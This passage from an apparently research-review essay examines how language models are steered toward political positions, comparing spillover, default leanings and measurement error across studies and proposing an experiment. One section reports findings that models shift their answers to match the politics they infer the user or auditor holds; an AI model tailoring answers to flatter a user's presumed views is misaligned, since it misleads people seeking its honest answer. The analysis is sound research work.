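*CLASH*, which supplied the earlier example of characters whose values change, also tested whether a model's own preferences affect steering. Its 345 dilemmas pit one value against another, such as safety against self-esteem. The test measures what the paper calls *conditional steerability*, which is how well a model can be moved towards one value when it conflicts with another:

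1. The model judges the dilemmas without any character description. This gives its default preference, from 0 (always safety) to 1 (always self-esteem).
2. It judges them again from the perspective of a character who cares about both values but puts safety first.
3. It does the same for a character who puts self-esteem first.
4. Steerability towards each value is the share of the available distance that the model covers.

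A model that starts at 0.8 and moves to 0.2 for the safety-first character has covered 0.6 of a possible 0.8, or 75%. This measure allows for the extra distance a model has to move when the target goes against its default leaning. If two models both end at 0.2, the one that started further away scores higher.

Even so, the more strongly a model preferred one value, the less steerable it tended to be towards the opposing value. The rank correlation was −0.243 across all models, −0.629 for Qwen models and −0.547 for Llama models. The Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models showed no significant correlation. Larger models were easier to steer overall, and smaller ones were more likely to be much easier to steer towards one value than the other.

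This supports the default view for some model families. It also suggests that defaults may matter less in more capable models, although the paper didn't report the correlation by size. The model had to predict whether a character would find an action acceptable, which is a different task from writing to a target position. A default could interfere with that prediction without having the same effect on an essay.

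### How far a model moves and how near it ends

A model's default also affects how researchers should measure steering. The 2026 audit of seven commercial models by Bućan and colleagues used two measures. *Displacement* is how far a persona moves a model from its default. *Proximity* is the distance that remains between the model and the end of the scale it is meant to reach, so a lower number is better. These are the averages for the most extreme economic personas:

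| Measure | Right-wing persona | Left-wing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 51.97 | 37.76 |
| Proximity (lower is closer) | 11.48 | 7.85 |

The models moved further when steered right (displacement) but ended closer to the target when steered left (proximity). Both can be true because most of the models started left of centre, so they had further to go when steered right.

Suppose a model starts at 60 on a scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left). A right-wing persona moves it to 11 and a left-wing one moves it to 92. It has moved 49 points right and only 32 points left, but it ends 11 points from the right-wing end and 8 from the left-wing end. As a share of the available distance, the two moves are almost equal, at 82% and 80%. (The audit's own figures don't add up as neatly, because its displacement also counts movement on the society axis.)

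For a user with a target position, where the model ends up matters more than how far it moves. The economic proximity figures fit the default view, since the models ended nearer the side they started on, but the difference is under 4 points. Reporting only displacement could suggest that models comply more readily with right-wing instructions, when they had just started further from the right.

The government axis doesn't fit this view. The models started at about 56 on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty). The most extreme authoritarian persona moved them to about 6, while the most extreme libertarian one moved them only to about 85. So they came closer to the authoritarian extreme, even though it was further from their default. The wording of the personas or the questions may have had more effect than the default here, and either could do the same on other axes.

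Very different defaults can also produce an average near the centre. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral option on 81.6% of questions, compared with 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An instruction has to move a model less far from a neutral answer than from an opposing one. As this would predict, Qwen was among the models that came closest to the mixed corners in the pilots with mixed targets, and Gemini was among those that stayed furthest away. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

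### Accommodating the person who seems to be asking

The left lean may depend partly on who the model infers is asking, rather than being a fixed property of the model, as Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. If a political questionnaire looks like an academic's work, and the model associates academics with a preference for left-wing answers, it may give left-wing answers to match that preference.

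Researchers gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and changed only one introductory sentence. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user said "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the researchers' main measure, which compares the models' answers with those of each party's supporters, the rightward shift was 8.0 times as large as the leftward one.

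On this reading, the leftward shift is small because the model already answers as if the user leans left. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this by asking the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the user gave no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. The figure was 87% for the progressive user and 19% for the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely user mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

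Models that leaned further left by default also moved further right for the conservative user (correlation 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign of accommodation, because they would expect a model with a strong ideology to resist. But if all six models ended in roughly the same place, those that started furthest left would have moved most, whether or not they were accommodating the user. The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only six models.

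The models' guesses about what the user wants have a similar weakness. A model that treats the left-wing answer as correct might predict that the user wants to hear it, so its guess could result from its default rather than cause it. A model could also treat the introductory sentence "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one, in which case it would be shifting rightward to follow instructions. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably plays some part.

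Another of their tests suggests that only a small part of the lean comes from the models tailoring their answers to an academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers introduced the user as an ordinary American answering a survey or as a retiree who had received one in the post. The answers moved right by 0.035 and 0.032 on their scale, compared with 0.47 when the user was introduced as the conservative Republican. If the lean were mainly a response to academics, replacing the academic should have moved the answers much further, unless the models also shift their answers left to suit ordinary Americans.

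Accommodation is also a weaker explanation for missed targets than for defaults. A user who asks for the case for a bigger defence budget has already said what they want to hear, so a model that accommodates them should reach the target. It would miss only if what it inferred about the user outweighed the request. With a mixed target, this could happen if the model inferred from support for a path to citizenship that the user is on the left. The miss would then come from one half of the target affecting the other, as the conflicting-signals view holds, and not from the default alone.

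## The view that much of the inconsistency comes from measurement

Researchers can't observe a model's stance directly. They choose a question, an answer format and a way of scoring, and each choice can change the result. Both explanations so far assume that missed targets reflect the model's stance, but on the measurement view, many misses come from unstable tests, and the two target positions may not conflict at all.

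Suppose a model is instructed to take left-wing positions on immigration and right-wing positions on the military. In an essay, it argues for a bigger defence budget with tighter audits. When a questionnaire asks whether Congress should cut wasteful military spending, it answers yes. A judge would probably score the essay as right-wing and the questionnaire answer as left-wing, although the same person could easily give both. If tests of mixed targets contain many questions like this, they will mark some models as off target even though those models are following their instructions.

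### Wording, option order and repetition

Moore and colleagues tested how much wording affects models' answers, using about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 generated the questions, along with paraphrases and translations. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability a model gave to each option and scored how much those probabilities varied between versions of a question. The score is 0 if the probabilities don't change and about 0.46 if the model flips completely between support and opposition.

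Large models (34 billion parameters or more) were at least as consistent as people. Across related questions on the same US topic, Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants. But its inconsistency varied widely by topic, from about 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia, which is close to the maximum. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, and tests of mixed targets use controversial topics by design.

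The comparison with people probably makes the models look more consistent than they are. A person's answer counts as fully one option or the other, so anyone who changes their answer registers the largest possible change. A model that shifts from 60% support to 40% also changes its preferred answer, but registers a change of only 20 percentage points. This might also help explain why base models looked more consistent than their fine-tuned versions, since a model that is close to undecided on everything will vary little from one question to the next.

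Moore and colleagues found that most models below 34 billion parameters favoured options partly because of their position in the list, a problem that was less common in larger models. Several of the steering studies in earlier sections used models below this size, and researchers testing them need to ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results.

Some variation appears even when the prompt doesn't change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran the same queries five times on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 with settings that allow little randomness. When the models predicted the emoji in a tweet, their answers to more than half of the queries differed between runs, while their answers to mathematics problems stayed highly consistent. Predicting emojis is very different from taking a political side, so the figure can't be applied to political questions.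 But the result shows why researchers studying the effect of wording should first repeat each prompt unchanged. Otherwise, they may attribute ordinary randomness to the wording.

Other evidence suggests that wording matters much less than the choice of model. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the model accounted for over 90% of the variation in political test results and phrasing for under 2%. Bućan and colleagues found that personas mattered far more than the choice of model. If both results hold generally, rewording a question should rarely undo the effect of a clear instruction.

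### Short and long answers

Answer format also affects consistency, though not always in the same direction. In Moore and colleagues' test, models were generally somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. With multiple-choice answers, a Japanese model built on Llama 2 was 57% more consistent across related questions, but Llama 2 was 20% less consistent.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from ten small models, the base and aligned versions of five model families. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should tell others about a health condition, and inferred each model's preferences among 301 values in two ways:

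1. **Short answers:** The model chose one of two actions, each linked to a set of values such as honesty or privacy. An algorithm designed to rate players in team games treated each choice as a win for one set of values over the other, and updated its estimate of how strongly the model preferred each value.
2. **Long answers:** The model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value that tended to appear earlier counted as a stronger preference.

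The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Long answers with different numbers of arguments also agreed only weakly with each other, especially when the comparison involved the shortest version. Alignment training improved consistency modestly. Preferences varied more on a second set of questions, about public issues such as crime and automation, than on the everyday dilemmas.

Part of the disagreement could come from the methods. Choosing an action and ordering a list of arguments are different tasks, and a model might put a strong argument last or choose an action for a reason that isn't among its listed values. The study therefore shows that researchers can't assume a short test predicts what a model will write at length, but it doesn't establish that the model's values change with the length of the answer.

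### Abstract principles and concrete votes

Barmettler compared two tests of language models on politics in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national policies several times a year. In the first test, 66 models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views, and he compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. In the second, nine models voted yes or no on 48 real referendums, using the government's information booklets, and he compared their votes with the parties' recommendations.

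On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and generally less with parties further to the right. Across the eight models compared on both tests, the average rank correlation between a party's position and its agreement with a model was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, where the models agreed most with parties in the centre. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't significantly predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the left or the right, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

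Some of this change comes from the scoring. The questionnaire had four options: "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes". If a party says "rather yes" and a model says "rather no", Barmettler's formula gives them 75% agreement. On a yes-or-no referendum, the same mild disagreement scores zero. This helps explain why agreement fell for every party, but it doesn't easily explain why it fell by 37 points for the Social Democrats and only 6 for the centre-right Liberals.

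The models may also have learned the results in training. The prompts gave the title and date of each vote, all from between 2021 and 2026, and GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 47 of 48. A model that reproduces how the country voted could look centrist without having centrist views.

Still, the study weakens predictions based on a model's default position. A model that scores as left-wing on a questionnaire may not lean left when a user asks about a particular defence bill, so the right-wing half of a mixed target may not be the harder one.

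The same votes also varied by language for some models. Consistency across German, French, Italian and Romansh ranged from 50% for Mistral Large to 98% for GPT-5.4.

### Prompts that ask for both sides

In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) tested consistency with prompts that invite opposite stances. They used a model to turn controversies described on Wikipedia into about 115,000 pairs of prompts. For example, they prompted a model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and separately to explain why it believes sweatshops are a necessary part of economic development. A judge model then rated how far the two responses agreed, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A pair with one refusal scored 50, and a pair with two refusals scored 100.

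Scores ranged from 7 for a base model, GLM-4.5-Air, to 69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 19 and the reasoning version 26. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but judging by their own figures, refusals seem to explain less of it. Without the pairs that included a refusal, Claude 3.5 Haiku would score about 71 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 69, so the gap between them and GPT-5 would remain.

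The VAL-Bench results are better evidence about how strongly models resist steering than about errors in measuring steering, even though a change of framing reverses many models' answers. A prompt that asks a model to explain why it believes something is close to an instruction to take that stance. A model that argues for both sides on request gets a low score on VAL-Bench, but it would do very well on a test of target positions. A model with a high score kept its own view when the prompt asked for another, which such a test would count as a missed target.

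### A gun-control question in conversations about abortion

A 2026 audit shows how scoring can affect evidence of spillover. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The conversations on abortion went like this:

1. The user revealed a position on abortion over several messages. There were five versions, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.
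2. The user asked whether abortion should be legal, then pressed twice for a direct answer.
3. The user asked the system to rate their politics from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal).
4. The user changed the subject, asked "should people just have free access to guns?", and again pressed twice for a direct answer.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, placed it on a scale from 0 to 10. For guns, 0 meant unrestricted access and 10 meant a near-total ban. If a user's views on abortion affected the answers about guns, answers to more liberal users would score higher.

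Only Grok showed this pattern. Its gun answers moved 0.27 points for each step in the user's position on abortion, or about 1.1 points from one extreme to the other. The slopes for GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral were close to zero, and Gemma refused every gun question.

Grok's result depends on the judge, however. It was statistically significant with the two judges' average scores but not with Opus 4.8's scores alone. The judges agreed much less about guns than about any other topic:

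| Topic | Correlation between judges' scores | Answers on which they differed by 3 or more points |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.92 | 1.8% |
| Catalan independence | 0.96 | 2.3% |
| Climate change | 0.96 | 0.5% |
| Nazism | 0.88 | 7.4% |
| Pineapple on pizza | 0.97 | 0.3% |
| Gun control | 0.40 | 21.8% |

One likely cause is one-word answers. Answering "No" to the gun question rejects free access without specifying what should replace it. On Timoneda's scale, it could mean a right to own guns with background checks (5) or a near-total ban (10). Two judges could apply the same instructions to the same answer and reasonably give it very different scores.

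Scoring answers without their context can make a model look inconsistent, as the answers about Nazism show. When the user pressed for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most systems replied only "Yes". The two judges saw this answer without the conversation, and in many cases one gave it 5 and the other 0 on a scale where 10 was the strongest condemnation. Gemma's average seemed to fall from 10 to about 5 under pressure. Gemma also seemed to condemn Nazism less firmly to neutral users than to sympathisers (p < 0.001). Both effects disappeared when Timoneda scored the short answers in context. He made the same correction for the answers about pizza but not for those about guns.

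The order of the questions may matter as well. Grok gave the user a political rating in 248 of 250 conversations, while the other systems did so in 73 to 167. Grok had therefore nearly always rated the user's politics just before the gun question, which could have made those politics influence its answer more. Asking about guns before asking for the rating would test this.

Even if Grok's spillover is real, these conversations give little support to the idea that one political position always spreads to others. All five systems that ever took a position on abortion moved towards the user's side, but four of them showed no meaningful spillover to guns. However, the users described their own views and never told the systems which stance to take.

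### Why equal noise can't create the gap

The main objection to the measurement view is that ordinary noise affects matched and mixed targets alike. Suppose a judge gives the wrong label to a share *e* of answers, whichever side they take. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If the true accuracy is 90% for both kinds of target and *e* is 10%, both will measure 82%, so this kind of noise can't produce a gap on average. It multiplies a true gap by 1 − 2*e*, so a gap of 20 points would shrink to 16.

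The judge in VAL-Bench shows the same shrinkage. Gupta and colleagues wrote some pairs of responses to agree completely and others to disagree completely. Human raters gave samples of these pairs average scores of 99 and 3, while the judge gave the full sets 82 and 8. The gap between the two kinds of pairs was 96 points for the human raters and about 73 for the judge.

In Liu, Diab and Fried's persona test, every stance appeared with both a congruous and an incongruous label, and GPT-4 scored them all in the same way. If GPT-4 mislabelled 5% of statements in each direction, the measured political gap of 16.6 points would slightly understate the true gap, which would be about 18 points.

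Noise in the model's own answers can turn a difference in the strength of its stances into a difference in accuracy, but something else must make one stance weaker than the other. Suppose a matched target moves a model's stance 2 units past the midpoint and a mixed target moves it only 1 unit. If the wording never varied, the model would hit both targets every time. If changes in wording shift each stance at random, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, accuracy falls to 98% for the matched target and 84% for the mixed one.

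### Faults that could create a gap

A measurement fault can explain the gap only if it affects mixed targets more than matched ones. This could happen if the judge is biased towards typical sets of views. Suppose the target position is support for the military. Given an ambiguous sentence about defence, the judge might classify it as a call for cuts if the speaker is identified as a liberal, but as support for the military, and so as matching the target, if the speaker is identified as a conservative.

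This would have to happen often to explain Liu and colleagues' result. If models really did as well with incongruous labels as with congruous ones, GPT-4 must have misread about 18% of their correct statements. That seems high for short statements that often just restate the stance, but the gun answers suggest that judges can make errors on that scale.

Hiding the persona from the judge would remove this bias, but the judge still needs to see the question. Timoneda's judges saw only the answer, so the user's identity couldn't sway them, but they misread "Yes" for the same reason. It is better to show the judge both the question and the answer, without the persona or the model's other answers. People should then check equal numbers of matched and mixed answers, because a judge can be accurate overall and still be biased against one kind.

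The scoring instructions need testing too. In a side analysis of replies to the user's statements about abortion, one of Timoneda's draft rules counted pushing back on the user as a lean towards the other side. Some replies told a user who wanted a total ban that there should be a few exceptions. One judge scored such a reply as 6 because it pushed back, and the other as 3 because it still favoured a near-total ban. In a small pilot, the two judges' scores correlated at −0.17. After he replaced the rule, they correlated at 0.73 on another small sample.

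Forced choices may also cause some of the inconsistency. A model with a mixed target might write a cautious answer that supports neither side clearly, and if the judge has to choose a side, about half of these answers will count as misses. Hedging could explain the whole drop from 92.5% to 75.9% in Liu and colleagues' test only if about 39% of statements with incongruous labels were that vague, assuming the rest were as accurate as those with congruous labels. It could more easily explain part of the drop, and letting the judge answer "neither" would show how much.

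Refusals raise the same question in a more extreme form. On abortion, Timoneda counted 7% of GPT-5.5's answers as refusals, compared with 76% of DeepSeek's and all of Gemma's. When he excluded refusals, DeepSeek's stance moved 1.53 points for each step in the user's position. When he scored them as 5, the midpoint, this fell to 0.36. If mixed targets lead to more refusals than matched ones, the choice of method could create or remove a gap between the two kinds of target.

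Forced yes-or-no questions can also create a gap when a model has a habit of giving the same answer. Two of the models in Barmettler's referendum test did this. Grok 4.20 voted no on 91% of progressive proposals and 94% of conservative ones, and Mistral Large on 78% and 88%. Imagine a model that ignores its target and answers no to everything, on a test where "yes" is the left-wing answer to both questions:

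| Target | Immigration: "Create a path to citizenship?" | Military: "Cut military spending?" | Both correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left on both | Miss | Miss | No |
| Right on both | Hit | Hit | Yes |
| Left on immigration, right on the military | Miss | Hit | No |
| Right on immigration, left on the military | Hit | Miss | No |

Per-issue accuracy is 50% for both kinds of target, but joint accuracy is 50% for matched targets and zero for mixed ones. This gap is unrelated to politics, because the same model scores zero on matched targets and 50% on mixed ones if the second question is changed to "Raise military spending?" Researchers who report joint accuracy should therefore ask each question in both directions. If reversing only one of the questions also reverses the gap, the gap comes from the wording.

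## What evidence separates the three views

If a model gets the immigration half of a mixed target right but misses the military half, all three views can explain the miss. But they predict different results if researchers change the other target, the pair of issues or the test.

| Question | Conflicting signals | Default leanings | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target on one issue affect accuracy on the other? | Yes, a target on the opposite side lowers it | No | Only if the scoring treats mixed targets differently |
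| Do left-right and right-left pairs fail equally often? | Yes, if spillover is equally strong both ways | Only if the default is equally strong on both issues | Depends on the wording of the questions |
| Does the gap grow with the correlation between the issues? | Yes | No | Only if the judge expects opinions to go together |
| Does the pattern survive a new format or judge? | Yes | Yes | No |

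No single row is enough to decide between the three views. A judge biased towards typical sets of views could produce the first three results that the conflicting-signals view predicts, so researchers need the last row to rule out that bias. But a gap that disappears in a new format may still have been real, because the new task may be so easy that the model hits every target.

### A calculation with spillover and a default leaning

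The numbers in this illustrative calculation are invented. Each instruction moves the stance on its own issue by 3 units towards the target. It also moves the stance on the other issue by *c* units in the same political direction. By default, the language model leans left by *d* units on both issues. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2 units then shifts each stance. An answer hits its target if the resulting stance is on the correct side of the midpoint.

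A right-wing military target paired with a left-wing immigration target therefore ends up on average 3 − *c* − *d* units past the midpoint. If *c* is 1 and *d* is 0, that is 2 units, or one standard deviation, and the accuracy is 84.1%. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer in each case.

| Target on this issue | Target on the other issue | Spillover only (*c* = 1, *d* = 0) | Default only (*c* = 0, *d* = 1) | Both (*c* = 1, *d* = 1) |
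|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 97.7% | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Right | Right | 97.7% | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| Left | Right | 84.1% | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| Right | Left | 84.1% | 84.1% | 69.1% |

Researchers need to test all four combinations of left and right targets, because comparing only left-left with left-right can make a default leaning look like a conflict. When a default leaning is the only cause, that comparison shows a gap of 13 points in joint accuracy, but the gap shrinks to about 1 point when right-right and right-left targets are included.

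They also need to choose carefully which cells to compare. When both causes are at work, a right answer in a right-right pair and the left answer in a mixed pair are both 93.3% accurate, so comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that neither cause exists.

Percentages can also make equal spillovers look unequal. In the last column, an opposing target on the other issue lowers accuracy by 6 points for left answers and 24 for right answers. Left answers lose less because they start close to 100%. Converting the accuracies back into distances past the midpoint gives 5, 3, 3 and 1 units. The matched cells average 4 and the mixed ones 2, and half that difference is *c*. The left cells also average 4 and the right ones 2, and half that difference is *d*.

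Even testing all four combinations can't rule out a biased judge. If a judge rejected about 14% of correct answers to mixed targets and made no other mistakes, a true accuracy of 97.7% would be measured as 84.1%, which would look just like spillover.

### Pairs of issues that set the views against each other

The default view and the conflicting-signals view make opposite predictions when a model leans left on one issue and right on the other. If each lean is 1 unit and there is no spillover, the model would reach both halves of the mixed target that agrees with its defaults 95.5% of the time, compared with 82.2% for each matched target and 70.8% for the opposite mixed target. If there were spillover but no default, the model would reach each matched target 95.5% of the time and each mixed target 70.8% of the time.

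Mistral Large would be a good candidate for this test because its defaults are liberal on immigration and conservative on policing. If "left on immigration, right on policing" were harder for it than "left on both", its defaults could not be the reason.

The immigration and military example also gives different predictions if the default is stronger on one issue. Barmettler found that models leaned significantly left in nine of 13 policy categories on the Swiss questionnaire, but security and foreign policy were among the four where they didn't. Suppose, then, that a model leans left by 2 units on immigration and not at all on the military, again without spillover:

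- **Left on immigration, right on the military:** 93% joint accuracy, the same as for left on both.
- **Right on immigration, left on the military:** 65% joint accuracy, the same as for right on both.

Here the two mixed targets differ by 28 points, entirely because of immigration. Spillover alone would make them equally hard to reach. A model's defaults on Swiss security questions are only a rough guide to its defaults on American defence spending, so researchers would have to measure the defaults again in the format they use for steering.

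### Whether spillover follows the links between issues

If models miss mixed targets because they have learned which opinions go together, they should miss more often when the issues are more strongly linked. Liu, Diab and Fried found this pattern for group labels, which did more harm on stances that divided the two groups more. For pairs of stances, the closest evidence comes from a model's internal workings.

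In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B either a liberal Democratic or a conservative Republican persona. They located 33 scales in its activations, such as soft to hard and good to bad, and measured how closely each pair aligned. They then pushed the activations along one scale while the model judged 1,000 common words on another.

The more closely two scales aligned, the more a push on one affected judgements on the other. The correlation was 0.59 under the liberal persona and 0.74 under the conservative one, but fell to 0.44 and 0.57 when the researchers predicted the effects from the opposite persona's alignments. Where one persona linked two concepts more closely than the other did, it also tended to show more spillover between them (correlation 0.69).

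Llama's political associations resembled those in partisan writing. Kozlowski and colleagues trained two models of an older kind, which learns word associations from text alone. They trained one on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and the other on conservative ones. The differences between these two models correlated at 0.67 with the differences between Llama's two personas. This fits the idea that models learn political associations from text.

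The experiment didn't test whether the effect persists once the model has an explicit instruction on the other issue. The researchers also changed the model's activations directly, and they targeted concepts rather than policy positions. A survey correlation between two issues might not match how closely the model's internal representations of them align.

Group labels may also create links that instructions naming only two positions would not. Across some 9,500 words, the liberal-conservative and good-bad scales were unrelated when the model had no system prompt (correlation 0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), and with the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were also closer to "good" (0.79). So *c* may not be a fixed property of a model, and the effect of a label such as "liberal" may overstate the interference between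 two instructions that name only positions.

In the commercial models that Bućan and colleagues tested, 12 personas concerning the economy or social order moved answers about foreign relations far less than answers on the other three axes. This also fits Converse's finding that the links between domestic and foreign issues were the weakest. However, none of the personas targeted foreign relations, so the results don't rule out that those questions are harder to shift in general.

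### Inverting people's opinions

One study reversed the political side of real people's opinions while keeping everything else about them the same. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained models to answer as particular people would. The relevant experiment used Swiss election candidates:

1. The researchers took 18 candidates, three from each of six parties, who had answered Smartvote, the questionnaire in Barmettler's first test.
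2. For each candidate, they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 yes-or-no answers. The copy first learned from example arguments, and then from rewards for giving the candidate's answer.
3. They tested each copy on 12 other questions, one per topic.
4. They reversed every answer, in both the training and the test questions, and repeated the process.

Before inversion, the average macro-F1 score was 66.9. Macro-F1 gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common answer. Random guessing scores 50. Two other models, trained the same way but not used for the inversion, scored 65.1 (Qwen3 8B) and 70.7 (Magistral 24B).

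Llama learned left-wing candidates better than centrist or right-wing ones. If its default leaning fully explained this, reversing the candidates' answers should swap the advantage. After the reversal, scores for the right-wing candidates, who now had left-wing answers, rose but stayed below the left-wing candidates' original scores. Scores for the left-wing candidates fell to roughly the right-wing candidates' original level. Berdoz and colleagues show these group scores only in a chart.

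They conclude that left-wing sets of opinions may be intrinsically easier to learn, but the results are hard to fit into one simple account. If a score depended only on which side the answers were on and how predictable the candidate was, the two results would contradict each other. The left-wing candidates fell to the right's starting level, which would mean that both groups were equally predictable. The right-wing candidates did not reach the left's starting level, which would mean that they were less predictable.

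Both results make sense if right-wing candidates are somewhat less predictable and inversion also makes every candidate harder to learn. Inversion might do this because it reverses even the answers that nearly all politicians share, which creates candidates unlike any real one.

Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Each group has six candidates with 12 test questions each, so its score is based on 72 answers. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is more than 5 percentage points, even if the answers are independent. In the summary on their project page, Berdoz and colleagues say the experiment "confirms" that the base model's bias isn't the only cause, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

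Another of their experiments supports the default view more directly. When the example arguments in the first stage of training were all progressive, scores for right-wing candidates fell sharply. Conservative arguments lowered scores for left-wing candidates, though by less. So what the model learned first affected which positions it could learn next. But a simple shift in the default should also have raised scores for the side the arguments favoured, and neither set of arguments did this consistently.

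The inversion can't test whether mixed targets conflict, because it doesn't change whether a set is matched or mixed. On a map with an economic and a social axis, it moves each candidate to roughly the opposite point. A left-progressive candidate becomes right-conservative, and a candidate with right-wing economic and progressive social views becomes economically left-wing and socially conservative.

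A small change would turn this into a four-combination test. The researchers could create two mixed versions of a left-wing candidate, one with the answers reversed on six of the 12 topics and one with them reversed on the other six. With the original and the full inversion, this would give all four combinations of left-wing and right-wing answers for the same candidate. If the mixed versions scored lower on average than the other two, the political side of the answers could not explain the difference.

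### What the earlier designs can separate

| Study | Can it separate conflict from defaults? | Main explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, by changing the label and keeping the stance | Labels may act differently from a second stance |
| Bućan and colleagues, pilots | Mostly, by averaging over all four corners | Questions that count towards two axes |
| Debevc and colleagues | Partly, by reporting each corner and the default | Personas that say more about economics than about social order |
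| Fu and colleagues | No, because the averages ignore direction | A shift towards the group or towards the opinion |
| Berdoz and colleagues | No, they test only the side | Harder-to-predict candidates |
| Röttger and colleagues | No, they steer one issue at a time | Issues with few arguments on one side |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, they train on one topic at a time | Whether a second target would override the spillover |

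The persona test by Liu and colleagues remains the best evidence against a pure default explanation. They also checked their judge, GPT-4, against crowdworkers' labels for 1,200 of the statements. The two sets of labels agreed closely (F1 of 96.3% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). These figures imply disagreement on about 6% of statements.

Incongruous personas supplied 40% of all the statements. If they supplied the same share of the sample, GPT-4's errors as a judge could account for the average gap of 9.7 points only if about two-thirds of the disagreements were correct statements from incongruous personas that GPT-4 rejected. This seems unlikely, but it is possible because many of the disagreements concerned statements that mentioned both stances or barely touched on the issue, and incongruous personas might produce more of those. A breakdown of the disagreements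 by type of persona would show whether they did.

Bućan and colleagues released every raw answer from the pilots, so anyone could supply some of the missing evidence by calculating separate results for the four corners, without running a model again.

Debevc and colleagues found that models' difficulty with authoritarian personas depended on the topic. Models tended to do better with authoritarian personas than with libertarian ones on political and economic topics, but they did much better with libertarian personas on some social topics. A single average for "authoritarian-left" hides these differences, so a test of mixed targets needs many pairs of issues. It also needs repeated runs, because one pass through the questionnaire gave an unreliable estimate of a model's position in their study.

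Fu and colleagues also found that when a user gave both a political identity and an opinion, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the shifts from each alone. This would be expected if a model relies less on a person's identity once it knows their opinion. But the opinions given with an identity were worded in that persona's voice, while those given alone were worded neutrally, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding the identity.

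### An experiment that could decide between them

A better experiment would give the model one of three instructions (left, right or none) on each issue in a pair, which makes nine conditions. With no instruction on either issue, the answers show the model's defaults. With an instruction on immigration alone, any change from the default in the military answers is spillover. Instructions on both issues would show how much of that spillover remains when the military has its own target, and the conflicting-signals view can be right only if some does.

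The experiment would work like this:

1. **Choose the pairs.** Use about 20 pairs of issues, with survey correlations from near zero to strong. Include some on which the model leans left on one issue and right on the other.
2. **Write the instructions.** Name only the two positions, in five different wordings, and vary which comes first. Half of the wordings should express a position as support for something and half as opposition to its opposite. A separate set can add group labels to measure their effect.
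3. **Collect the answers.** Run each wording five times. Ask for a short text on both issues and, in a separate conversation, for answers to yes-or-no questions in both directions.
4. **Score the stances.** Use at least two model judges that see the question and the answer but not the instructions. Let them choose "neither", and have people check equal numbers of matched and mixed answers.
5. **Report every cell.** Give per-issue accuracy, joint accuracy and the strength of each stance for all nine conditions, and count refusals separately.

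This comes to 4,500 texts per model, about half the number of questionnaire answers per model in the main study by Bućan and colleagues. Each of the four combinations of targets would have 500 texts, enough to detect a 5-point difference between matched and mixed targets if answers are independent. Answers about the same pair of issues probably aren't independent, so adding pairs would help more than adding repetitions.

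*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) shows why spillover should be scored separately. The researchers steered Llama 3.2 3B towards one of four values, such as social justice, in answers to questions about climate policy. Judges then compared each steered answer with an unsteered one, so a score of 50% means no change.

| Method | Answers with more emphasis on the target value | Answers with more emphasis on the other values |
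|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Corrected for overlap | 56.8% | 42.9% |

The researchers subtract the second figure from the first and report that the difference improved from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the improvement came from the other values falling below 50%, while the effect on the target value hardly changed. Ordinary steering didn't increase the other values on average, even though the steering directions overlapped heavily. A test of political targets should therefore report both the effect on the target and the effect on other values.

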